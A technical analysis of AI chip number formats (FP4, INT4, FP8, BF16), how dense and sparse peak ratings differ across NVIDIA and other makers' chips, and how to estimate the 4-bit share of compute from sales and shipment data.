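# AI chip output by numerical precision: estimating the share that supports FP4 and INT4, and what it does to compute totals

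## Number formats and why chip speed depends on them

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs); Google designs its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Analysts usually estimate a company's or country's computing capacity by counting its chips and multiplying by the speed of each chip in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation.

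A chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. The chip represents each number with a fixed number of bits, commonly 16, 8 or 4. The number of bits is called the precision, and the way they encode the number is called the number format. Most newer chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Any total for "AI compute" therefore depends on the choice of format, whether or not it is stated, and that choice can change the total several-fold.

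These chips handle both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running examples through the model and correcting its errors. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. For each linear layer, the basic building block, inference needs one large matrix multiplication as data passes forward through the model. Training needs two more to send corrections backward. This backward pass also adds numerical difficulties, which is one reason short formats are harder to use in training.

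### How the bits encode a number

A floating-point format is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold its digits. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, a standard that engineers from seven chip and cloud companies wrote together, give the rule as

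value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where S, E and M are the three fields read as whole numbers, m is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a constant for each format. When E is zero the rule changes to (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × M / 2^m, which allows the format to represent zero and a few very small values. A name such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, with the sign bit taken for granted.

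| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Values from 1 up to but not including 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| INT4 | none: a 4-bit whole number | 7 | 1 |

Google developed BF16 after finding that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa (Wang and Kanwar, 2019, *BFloat16*). BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of the older 32-bit format, FP32, but cuts the mantissa from 23 bits to 7. It therefore has the same range as FP32, and programmers can switch between the two with little trouble.

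Eight-bit formats force a harder tradeoff between range and precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed E4M3 for weights and activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) and E5M2, which has more range but less precision, for the gradients that carry corrections backward in training. E4M3 drops the codes for infinity and reuses most of the codes for invalid results, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

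With four bits, one can work out the whole format by hand. FP4 has a bias of 1. An exponent field of 0 gives 0 and 0.5, a field of 1 gives 1 and 1.5, a field of 2 gives 2 and 3, and a field of 3 gives 4 and 6. Adding the sign produces everything the format can express, shown here beside INT4, the 4-bit integer format that ONNX's *4 bit integer types* defines:

| Format | All representable values |
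|---|---|
| FP4 | −6, −4, −3, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| INT4 | −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

FP4 and INT4 both have sixteen codes, though FP4 uses two of them for zero. Two values of either format fit in one byte. INT4 values are evenly spaced, while FP4 values are closer together near zero, where the weights and activations of typical networks also cluster, according to NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations*. This is the usual argument for FP4 over INT4. A count of "4-bit" chips covers two different kinds of arithmetic, and a chip with fast circuits for one may have none for the other.

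### Why short formats need shared scale factors

Most numbers in a neural network are small fractions, and FP4 on its own rounds anything smaller than 0.25 to zero. To avoid this, software divides a group of numbers by a common scale factor before rounding, then multiplies by the same factor afterwards.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.12. Dividing the group by a scale of 0.02 moves that weight to 6, the top of the FP4 range. A weight of 0.045 becomes 2.25, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.04, which is a tolerable error. If the group also contains an outlier of 3, the scale has to rise to 0.5. The 0.12 then becomes 0.24 and rounds to zero, as does every smaller weight.

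An outlier does less damage when fewer values share its scale, so 4-bit formats use one scale per short block, whereas FP8 often manages with one for an entire tensor (a grid of weights or activations). *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of group size on 10,752 tensors from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, by dividing the largest value in each group by the group's typical size (its root mean square). At the 75th percentile, this ratio was 11.97 with one scale for a whole channel (a long row of values), 2.96 with blocks of 32 values, and 2.39 with blocks of 16.

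The two commercially important 4-bit floating-point formats use those block sizes. MXFP4, from the specification by Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, gives each block of 32 values one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two (the E8M0 format). NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores the scale in E4M3, which also allows scales between powers of two. Both formats use the same fifteen FP4 values for individual elements.

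For the 0.12 block, the basic MX rule yields a scale of 1/64. Dividing 0.12 by that scale gives 7.68, which exceeds the format's maximum of 6 and is clipped to it, or about 0.094 after scaling back. Rounding the scale up to 1/32 avoids the clipping, but then the largest weight is scaled to about 4, the value 6 goes unused, and the small weights have coarser steps than they needed. An E4M3 scale can come close to the ideal 0.02. E4M3 covers a much narrower range than E8M0, so NVFP4 adds a second scale, in FP32, for the whole tensor.

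The scales also take up memory, bringing the total to 4.25 bits per value for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4, which also stores one FP32 number per tensor. They take up chip area too, though NVIDIA evidently thought NVFP4's accuracy justified it. According to the area model in *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), shrinking blocks from 32 values to 16 enlarges a tensor core, the unit that multiplies matrices, by 2%. At the smaller block size, using an E4M3 scale instead of a power-of-two scale adds 12.6%.

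Integers can share scales in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that floating point was often more accurate at 4 bits, but an integer version of NVFP4 could beat it after a mathematical rotation spread outliers across neighbouring values.

### Why halving the bits usually doubles the speed

Chip speed depends on number format partly because lower-precision multiplier circuits are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Wang and Kanwar state that a multiplier's physical size grows with the square of the mantissa width. Long multiplication follows the same pattern, with sixteen single-digit products for two four-digit numbers but only four for two two-digit numbers. They put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of one for FP16 (an older 16-bit format with a longer mantissa) and an eighth of the size of one for FP32.

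By the square rule alone, halving the bits should more than double a chip's speed. Counting the leading 1 that the formula supplies, BF16 multiplies 8 digits by 8, E4M3 multiplies 4 by 4 and E2M1 multiplies 2 by 2, so the multiplier should shrink fourfold at each step. The rest of the circuitry shrinks less. NVIDIA's tensor cores add up 4-bit products in a wider format and deliver the total in FP32, so their adders don't shrink fourfold. The chip also has to bring the numbers to the multipliers, and halving the bits lets the same wires and memory carry twice as many values per second. Doubling the operations matches that rate, and it is the ratio designers have usually chosen. Moving less data and doing simpler arithmetic also save energy, as NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* notes for 4-bit operations in particular.

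Designers don't have to keep to that ratio, though. In a 2023 study of 47 accelerators, the research group Epoch AI found that chips with dedicated units were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, 13 times as fast in INT8 and 18 times as fast in INT4. It attributed the gains partly to other improvements, such as new instructions for matrix multiplication.

On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, speed does not always follow the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the rate. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists speeds relative to BF16 for two Blackwell versions, GB200 and its successor GB300. On both, 8-bit and 6-bit formats run at the same speed, twice the BF16 rate. FP4 runs at four times the BF16 rate on GB200 and six times on GB300, which makes it three times as fast as FP8 on GB300.

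By contrast, NVIDIA cut INT8 speed by 97% between the GB200 and the GB300. It rates a GB200 rack of 72 chips at 720 quadrillion INT8 operations per second, and a GB300 rack at 24 quadrillion. The rate for FP8, which also has eight bits, is 720 quadrillion for both racks. Physical limits are unlikely to explain the cut, because Chen and colleagues calculate that integer circuits with block scaling take less area and energy than floating-point ones at the same throughput. NVIDIA gave the chip area to the formats it expected customers to want. Anyone estimating compute therefore has to look up the rate for each chip and format, because multiplying the 16-bit rate by two or four will sometimes give the wrong answer.

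### Peak rates and what chips achieve

The rate to look up is the dense peak rate, which is the maker's stated maximum number of operations per second for a format on ordinary matrices. Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" rate, which applies only when software has set values in one of the matrices to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. For most formats, the sparse rate is exactly double the dense rate.

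GB300 is an exception, and an easy one to trip over. NVIDIA publishes the ratings for a whole rack, the GB300 NVL72, with sparsity unless it notes otherwise. One has to remove the sparsity and then divide by 72:

| Format | Rack rating as published (quadrillion operations per second) | Dense, whole rack | Dense, per chip (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 360 sparse | 180 | 2,500 |
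| FP8 | 720 sparse | 360 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | 1,440 sparse, 1,080 dense | 1,080 | 15,000 |

NVIDIA's description of the Blackwell Ultra chip confirms ratings of 15,000 dense and 20,000 sparse for FP4, and 5,000 dense for FP8. Halving the sparse FP4 rating out of habit would give 10,000 per chip, a third less than the actual dense rate.

No real workload runs at a chip's peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a workload achieves, and Epoch AI gives 20% to 70% as the likely range for training. Each number format has its own peak, so a utilisation figure is close to useless without the format. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, reports that GB300 chips each reached 1,233 trillion operations per second while training DeepSeek-V3,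 a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is 25% of the FP8 peak, 49% of the BF16 peak, and 8% of the FP4 peak, which does not apply to this 8-bit run.

### What a chip can do and what its owner does with it

A peak rate measures how fast a chip can compute, but not which formats its owner will use. A chip with native FP4 support, meaning circuits that multiply FP4 values directly, may only ever be used for BF16.

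Workloads described as "4-bit" usually mix several number formats. When NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model for *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, they kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16 because training diverged when every linear layer was in FP4. They also kept the attention components, which relate each word of a text to the others, in wider formats, and the main copy of the weights in FP32. Other "4-bit" workloads may do no 4-bit arithmetic at all. NVIDIA's inference software, TensorRT, supports INT4 only for weights, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*. It stores the weights at 4 bits and converts them to a wider format before multiplying. This storage-only use saves memory, but the multiplication does not run at a 4-bit rate.

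A single chip supports several number formats, and every estimate of "4-bit chips" depends on this. NVIDIA lists FP64, FP32, TF32 (a 19-bit variant of FP32), FP16, BF16, INT8, FP8, FP6 and FP4 for Blackwell. Since FP4 and BF16 chips aren't produced separately, chips are counted by the formats they can run, and the same chip belongs to several classes. If makers shipped 100 chips, and all of them could run BF16, 90 could also run FP8 and 60 could also run FP4, the shares would be 100%, 90% and 60%. These add up to 250% because many chips are counted more than once.

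A chip's peak rates in different number formats cannot be added together, because they are alternative ratings for the same tensor cores. A GB300 is rated at 2,500 trillion dense operations per second in BF16, 5,000 trillion in FP8 or 15,000 trillion in FP4. A data centre's compute total therefore depends on the format used. With 100,000 of these chips, its dense peak is 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second in BF16, 5 × 10^20 in FP8 or 1.5 × 10^21 in FP4, with the same hardware and electricity connection in each case.

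## Deciding which chips count as supporting 4-bit formats

Anyone estimating the 4-bit share first needs a rule for which chips belong in the class. At least four rules are defensible, and they give very different answers. From loosest to strictest:

| Test | What the chip must do |
|---|---|
| Storage | Hold values in memory at 4 bits, whatever format it multiplies them in |
| Native | Multiply 4-bit values directly |
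| Speed | Multiply 4-bit values at a higher rate than 8-bit values |
| Training | Multiply a 4-bit format that developers can train models with |

### Storage: nearly every chip passes

Using a 4-bit format only for storage requires software but no special circuits. Modular's *qmatmul_gpu* code for NVIDIA GPUs packs eight 4-bit integer weights into each 32-bit word of memory and, like TensorRT, widens the weights before multiplying them.

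Storing data in 4 bits can speed up a model a great deal without any 4-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's *An efficient decoding Grouped-Query Attention with low-precision KV cache* examines the KV cache, the stored data about earlier text that a language model rereads for each new token. In its example, the attention step performs 8 operations per byte read with a BF16 cache and 32 with an INT4 cache. An A100 (NVIDIA's main data-centre chip of 2020) would need roughly 150 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy at their BF16 rate, and its successor, the H100, would need roughly 300. Memory reads therefore limit the speed of this step on both chips, and cutting the bytes to a quarter could make it up to four times as fast.

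Storing numbers in 4 bits does not raise a chip's peak rate. Almost any processor can unpack 4-bit numbers, so a 4-bit share based on storage would be near 100% and would not help estimate compute.

### Native support: INT4 left before FP4 arrived

NVIDIA's support for 4-bit arithmetic has not followed a simple progression in which each generation of chips keeps the formats of the last and adds shorter ones.

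NVIDIA's first tensor cores, in the Volta generation, accepted only FP16. The next generation, Turing, added 8-bit, 4-bit and 1-bit integers, as *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) describes. Ampere, the A100's generation, kept INT4, and NVIDIA's data sheet rates the A100 at 1,248 trillion dense INT4 operations per second, twice its INT8 rate. Hopper, the H100's generation, dropped INT4, and *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) notes that the format is missing from NVIDIA's Hopper white paper. Ada, which followed Hopper by a few months, kept INT4.

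A format's absence from a white paper is weak evidence that a chip doesn't support it. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) settled the question for INT4 on Hopper by disassembling compiled programs to see which instructions each chip ran. On Ampere and Ada, the compiler turned an INT4 matrix multiplication into a tensor-core instruction. On Hopper, it turned the same command into a series of ordinary integer multiply-and-add instructions, which run on the chip's much slower general-purpose cores. Hopper's newer matrix instructions, called wgmma, don't accept INT4 either.

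An INT4 program will run on an H100 and give correct answers even though the chip lacks native INT4 support, so software compatibility is a poor guide to which chips support the format natively.

Blackwell brought 4-bit arithmetic back, this time as floating point instead of integer. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a Hot Chips conference presentation by two NVIDIA engineers (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), marked FP4 and FP6 as new. For the data-centre version of Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* lists TF32, the 16-bit formats, INT8, and floating-point formats of 4, 6 and 8 bits, but not INT4, as the types that the new matrix instructions accept.

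| Generation | Example, with launch year | Native INT4 | Native FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100, 2017 | no | no |
| Turing | T4, 2018 | yes | no |
| Ampere | A100, 2020 | yes | no |
| Hopper | H100, 2022 | no | no |
| Ada | L4, 2023 | yes | no |
| Blackwell | B200, 2024 | not listed | yes |

A class defined as "FP4 or INT4" includes the A100, and even the small T4 from 2018, but excludes the H100, which processes 8-bit numbers about three times as fast as the A100.

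Counting chips that support either format can produce strange results. Suppose a company has 200 A100s, 500 H100s and 300 B200s. Its "FP4 or INT4" share is 50%, and its FP4 share is 30%. If it replaces all its A100s with H100s, its fleet gets faster in every format that current software mainly uses, yet the "FP4 or INT4" share falls to 30%, while the FP4 share stays the same. It makes more sense to report the two formats separately and treat INT4 on older chips as a footnote to the FP4 figure.

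Data sheets can also omit a format that the chip supports. A second NVIDIA data sheet for the A100 has no INT4 row, though the chip is the same. Epoch AI builds its dataset of more than 180 AI chips largely from such documents and warns that it often leaves columns empty. An empty INT4 cell may mean that the chip lacks the circuits, or only that the maker stopped advertising them. When a data sheet omits a format, the maker's instruction reference or a disassembly like the one above can help show whether the chip supports it.

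Software does not always use a chip's 4-bit circuits. *Hand-Written PTX Tensor-Core GEMM Kernels* (2026) compared two ways of running INT4 multiplication on an L4. One used WMMA, a convenient programming interface that expands INT4 operations in software. The other called the chip's native INT4 instruction and ran 2.2 to 4.3 times as fast. The L4 passes the test for native support, but a programmer who used WMMA would have seen little sign of it.

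### Speed: a native format may bring no extra compute

Native support for a format doesn't by itself raise a chip's compute total. Blackwell, for example, multiplies FP6 natively but only at its FP8 rate, so FP6 saves memory without raising peak throughput. A chip could also support FP4 natively without running it faster than FP8.

NVIDIA's chips don't. Tirumala and Wong give the rates for one streaming multiprocessor, the block of circuitry that NVIDIA repeats many times across a GPU. The figures are multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle on dense matrices:

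| Format | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 and BF16 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| FP8 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| FP6 | none | 8,192 |
| FP4 | none | 16,384 |

A chip's peak rate is such a figure multiplied by the number of these blocks, by the clock frequency, and by two, because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. All of NVIDIA's chips with native FP4 pass the speed test, as does the A100 for INT4.

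### Training: a chip can start to pass after it has shipped

The strictest test excludes the A100 because NVIDIA presented the chip's INT8, INT4 and binary modes as support for inference. INT4's evenly spaced values are also poorly suited to the small corrections made during training.

Blackwell is harder to classify because its status changed after launch. In their 2024 presentation, Tirumala and Wong rated a GB200 rack at 720 quadrillion operations per second for training and 1,440 for inference, which are its sparse FP8 and FP4 ratings. NVIDIA was therefore treating FP4 as an inference format at that point. A year later its researchers published the NVFP4 training method described above, and by early 2026 the company had used NVFP4 in a standard training benchmark. The B200 therefore went from failing the training test to passing it without any change to its hardware.

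This makes the training test awkward for a time series. An analyst who applies it has to state the dates of both the judgement and the chips. The analyst must also decide which format is good enough, since a chip that supports only MXFP4 has coarser scale factors than one that supports NVFP4.

For most estimates, the best rule is the speed test applied to FP4 alone. It depends only on the hardware, excludes chips whose 4-bit support adds no compute, and separates NVIDIA's Hopper chips from its Blackwell chips. A count based on it should also include Blackwell products outside the best-known lines. NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) describes a server card with a peak FP4 rate of 4 quadrillion operations per second. That is a fraction of a B200's rate, but the two count equally in a tally of units.

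### NVIDIA's dense peak rates

NVIDIA sells its Blackwell chips in two main forms. HGX boards carry eight GPUs and work with x86 processors. GB systems pair the GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors, usually in racks of 72 GPUs, and run them at higher power. The two forms have different ratings, so they need separate rows. All figures are dense and per GPU, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Status in November 2026 | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit rate ÷ 8-bit rate |
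|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | launched 2020 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 1,248 (INT4) | 2 |
| H100, H200 | launched 2022 and 2023 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | none | – |
| B200 (HGX) | shipping | 2,250 | 4,500 (FP8) | 9,000 (FP4) | 2 |
| GB200 | shipping | 2,500 | 5,000 (FP8) | 10,000 (FP4) | 2 |
| B300 (HGX) | shipping | 2,250 | 4,500 (FP8) | 13,500 (FP4) | 3 |
| GB300 | shipping | 2,500 | 5,000 (FP8) | 15,000 (FP4) | 3 |
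| Rubin | shipping, production ramping up | 4,000 | 17,500 (FP8) | 35,000 (FP4) | 2 |

The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet, and the H100 figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, which also confirms that the chip has no FP4 tensor cores. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic ratings. For the B200 and GB200, NVIDIA's Blackwell data sheet of October 2025 lists sparse ratings for each GPU and notes that the dense rate is half. The B300 figures are the board ratings on NVIDIA's HGX page divided by eight. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's page on the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The ratings for Rubin in these formats are the same on NVIDIA's HGX page but are still marked preliminary there.

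### The B300's extra FP4 speed

NVIDIA raised the dense FP4 rate by half from the B200 to the B300 and left the FP8 and BF16 rates unchanged, so the ratio of FP4 to FP8 rose from two to three. Both chips have 208 billion transistors and use the same manufacturing process, so the gain required a trade-off. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), NVIDIA optimised the tensor cores for NVFP4 at the expense of other formats. These included INT8, as the rack ratings above show, and FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations. The FP64 rate of an eight-GPU board fell from 296 trillion operations per second to 10 trillion.

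NVIDIA rates both the B200 board and the B300 board at 144 quadrillion sparse FP4 operations per second, so an analyst who uses sparse ratings would conclude that the B300 is no faster at FP4 than the B200.

Guessing is no safer. When NVIDIA announced the chip, it gave the dense FP4 rate and little else, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* filled in the rest from the usual ratios, marking its 8-bit guesses with question marks:

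| B300 rating (trillion operations per second) | Early estimate | NVIDIA's later rating |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| FP8, dense | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| INT8, dense | 7,500 | about 165 |

The estimates for FP4 and FP8 were 50% too high. The estimate for INT8 was too high by a factor of about 45.

In the training benchmark mentioned above, 512 GB300 chips using NVFP4 finished 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200 chips had with FP8 in the previous round, although the chips' peak rates in these formats differ by a factor of three. This suggests that the peak ratio overstates the benefit for training. The result isn't a pure test of number formats, because the chips differ in other ways and the software had several months to improve between rounds.

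### Rubin's two FP4 ratings

For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 35 quadrillion FP4 operations per second per GPU for training and 50 quadrillion for inference. According to the footnotes, the training figure is dense and the inference figure is sparse, so the separate labels need not mean that the chip has two kinds of 4-bit circuit.

Older sparse ratings depend on zeros that software sets in advance. According to NVIDIA's description of the Rubin architecture, the chip can create zeros while it runs, without any preparation of the model's weights. In NVIDIA's example, attention, the chip first multiplies two dense matrices to score how strongly each token relates to the others. As it loads those scores for the next step, it compresses them by keeping two of every four and recording their positions. It then normalises only the scores it kept, and the final multiplication skips the rest.

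That makes the sparse rating more relevant to real inference than it was on earlier chips. ServeTheHome (2026) reports from Hot Chips that NVIDIA intends its sparsity and compression features for training as well. Still, the first of the two attention multiplications in NVIDIA's example is dense, and the example doesn't cover the large linear layers. The 35 figure is the right one to compare with other chips' dense ratings. Halving the 50 figure out of habit gives 25, which is more than a quarter too low.

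Rubin's throughput is 1.6 times the GB300's in BF16, 3.5 times in FP8 and 2.3 times in FP4. Compared with the GB200, it is about 3.5 times as high in both FP8 and FP4, as SemiAnalysis also calculates. NVIDIA attributes part of the gain to tensor cores that process twice as much data per clock cycle. Rubin also has 224 streaming multiprocessors, against 160 in a full Blackwell Ultra chip. The BF16 gain is not much more than that increase alone would produce, so NVIDIA probably limited the doubling to the shorter formats.

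Rubin's dense INT8 rate is 250 trillion operations per second, less than half that of the A100, which is six years older. Taking "8-bit" to mean INT8 would therefore rank NVIDIA's newest chips below ones that data centres are retiring. The FP8 rating is the one to use for Hopper and later chips, but the A100 has no FP8 circuits, so INT8 is its only 8-bit rating.

The gap between FP4 and BF16 performance is wider on Rubin than on the GB300. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 2 × 10^21 operations per second for FP4 inference, which is 12.5 times the site's BF16 figure of 1.6 × 10^20.

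### Other makers' chips

Other makers added FP4 support at different times, and some of their recent chips still lack it. The table below lists each chip's dense throughput in trillions of operations per second. These ratings are rounded launch figures, approximate and unchecked, so the maker's current data sheet is a better source for any figure a reader depends on. The table includes NVIDIA's H20, a slower Hopper chip that the company designed for China under US export rules. The last column covers FP4 only, so "none" doesn't rule out INT4 support.

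| Chip | Launched or announced | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | launched 2024 | 150 | 300 | none |
| AMD MI300X | launched 2023 | 1,300 | 2,600 | none |
| AMD MI355X | launched 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| AMD MI455X (MI400 series) | announced for 2026 | – | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | launched 2025 | 2,300 | 4,600 | none |
| Amazon Trainium2 | launched 2024 | 670 | 1,300 | none |
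| Amazon Trainium3 | launched 2025 | 670 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | launched 2025 | 750–800 | 1,500–1,600 (INT8) | none |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | announced for 2026 | – | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | launched 2026 | – | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The choice of test matters most for Trainium3. It accepts FP4 values but multiplies them no faster than 8-bit ones, so it passes the native test but fails the speed test. The test used has to be stated in any estimate that includes Amazon's chips, because this product line alone could noticeably change the total.

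The TPU v7 shows why launch dates are a bad proxy for format support. Google launched it after the B200, and its 8-bit rate is about the same, but it has no FP4 rating. An analyst who assumed that every leading chip of 2025 had FP4 would wrongly count all of Google's output from that generation as supporting it.

### Common misreadings

Mixing sparse and dense ratings is the easiest mistake to make, partly because some chipmakers' tables don't list both for every format. On NVIDIA's page for the GB200 rack, the FP4 row lists a sparse figure of 1,440 quadrillion operations per second and a dense figure of 720, while the FP8 row lists only a sparse figure, also 720. A reader who compares the two 720s will wrongly conclude that FP4 is no faster than FP8 and that the chip fails the speed test. The dense FP8 rate is 360, half the dense FP4 rate.

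Mixing sparse and dense ratings can also overstate or understate the gains between chip generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put Rubin's early ratings at 3.3 times Blackwell Ultra's for FP4 and 1.6 times for FP8. The FP4 ratio divides Rubin's sparse rating of 50 by Blackwell Ultra's dense rating of 15. The FP8 ratio divides a Rubin rating of about 16, evidently dense, by Blackwell Ultra's sparse rating of 10. With dense ratings throughout, and NVIDIA's current figures for Rubin, the ratios are 2.3 for FP4 and 3.5 for FP8, so FP8 gained more than FP4, the opposite of what the article reported.

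NVIDIA's own comparisons need the same care. NVIDIA says Rubin offers five times Blackwell's FP4 compute for inference, but this compares 50 petaFLOP/s with sparsity on Rubin to 10 petaFLOP/s without it on Blackwell. It also says Blackwell Ultra has 7.5 times the compute of the H100 and H200, based on FP4 for the new chip and FP8 for the old ones. That comparison is fair for a customer who plans to switch formats, but the gain is 2.5 times if both chips use FP8.

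Confusion over what counts as one chip causes errors of a factor of two. A "GB200 Superchip" contains two GPUs and one Grace processor, but people often shorten the name to "GB200", which can also mean a single GPU from that system. Adding to the confusion, 20 quadrillion operations per second is the correct rating for one GPU in sparse FP4, a superchip in dense FP4, and a superchip in sparse FP8. Multiplying the superchip's dense FP4 rating by the number of GPUs doubles the total.

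Each Blackwell or Rubin GPU also consists of two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. For a while NVIDIA counted dies as GPUs when it named its systems. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia shows off its latest data center GPU, the Blackwell Ultra* refers to the eight-GPU B300 board as the "HGX B300 NVL16", and Tom's Hardware explained that the planned "NVL144" rack for Rubin would hold 72 packages. NVIDIA now calls that rack the NVL72. Dividing the rack's rating by the 144 in its old name gives half of each GPU's real speed, and using GPU counts from announcements of that period may double the number of chips.

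The gap between HGX and GB versions is smaller, but it is still worth avoiding comparisons that mix them. GB versions of Blackwell are about 11% faster in every format in the table. The FP4 improvement from B200 to B300 is 50% when both chips are the same version, but it is 67% when comparing a GB300 with a B200 on an HGX board, and 35% when comparing a B300 on an HGX board with a GB200. Rubin doesn't have this problem because NVIDIA gives both versions the same ratings in these formats.

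Secondary tables can contain simple errors too. In his notes on the B300, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists the HGX version's FP4 rate as 18,000 dense and 14,000 sparse. The two figures must be swapped, because skipping zeros can't lower a chip's peak rate, and his text below the table gives the dense rate as 14,000. Checking that no dense rate exceeds its sparse counterpart takes a few seconds per chip and will catch this kind of error.

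## Estimating the 4-bit share from sales and shipment data

Once each chip model has a format class and a rating, the 4-bit share is one sum divided by another:

4-bit share = (units × rating, summed over chips with FP4) ÷ (units × rating, summed over all chips)

Setting every rating to 1 gives the share by units. The number of units is the difficult input because few makers publish it. Most do publish revenue, so analysts usually take a maker's AI chip revenue for a quarter, split it among chip models, and divide each part by that model's average price. They then compare the result with any shipment figures the maker has disclosed. Epoch AI built its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, largely this way and explains the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

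### From revenue to chip counts

NVIDIA reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking. From February to October 2025, the division took in $131.4 billion, including $111.0 billion for computing. Epoch AI uses only the computing revenue. It assumes that 95% to 99% of this came from hardware, because software and cloud services earned only about $2 billion in 2024.

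The next step is to split sales by model. NVIDIA doesn't consistently publish this split, but its executives comment on product sales in earnings calls, and Epoch AI builds the split from those remarks. A new generation can take over quickly. Blackwell earned $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. In the following quarter it made up nearly 70% of computing revenue. By the quarter to October 2025, Hopper earned only about $2 billion, according to the transcript on VectorShift. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) gives $51.2 billion for the whole data-centre division. Applying one average split to all of 2025 would count too few Hoppers in the winter and too many in the autumn.

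The price is the weakest input. Epoch AI collects press reports and analysts' estimates and settles on a range for each chip:

| Chip | Assumed price per GPU |
|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, sold in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, sold in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, sold in 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 |

The ranges are wide partly because buyers often get the GPU as part of a larger system. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC puts it at about $36,000. Some of that money pays for networking equipment, which NVIDIA reports separately, and some goes to other companies that assemble some of the servers. The GB200 range is therefore lower than most rack prices would suggest.

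A model's share of revenue can be far from its share of units, because newer chips cost more. The quarter to April 2025 is a good example. Of every $100 million of computing revenue, roughly $70 million came from Blackwell, $13 million from the H20 and the remaining $17 million from the H100 and H200. Dividing by the middle of each price range gives:

| Chip | Revenue | Units | Share of units | Share of 8-bit compute |
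|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $70 million | 1,880 | 51% | 85% |
| H100 and H200 | $17 million | 660 | 18% | 12% |
| H20 | $13 million | 1,140 | 31% | 3% |

"Nearly 70% Blackwell" corresponded to about half the chips and 85% of the computing power. If a news report gives a generation's share without naming the measure, the figure could be any of the three measures.

NVIDIA's fiscal quarters also run a month later than calendar quarters. Epoch AI adjusts for this by assuming even sales within each quarter. The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue represents about 296,000 GPUs for November 2024 to January 2025, and two-thirds of that, for November and December, is 197,000. The table in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists 201,000 for the last calendar quarter of 2024. But sales were rising steeply, so more of the 296,000 probably shipped in January than the even split implies.

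### Checking the counts against NVIDIA's disclosures

In late 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that, excluding China, the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. The Blackwell figure counts dies, two per GPU, so it is equivalent to 3 million GPUs.

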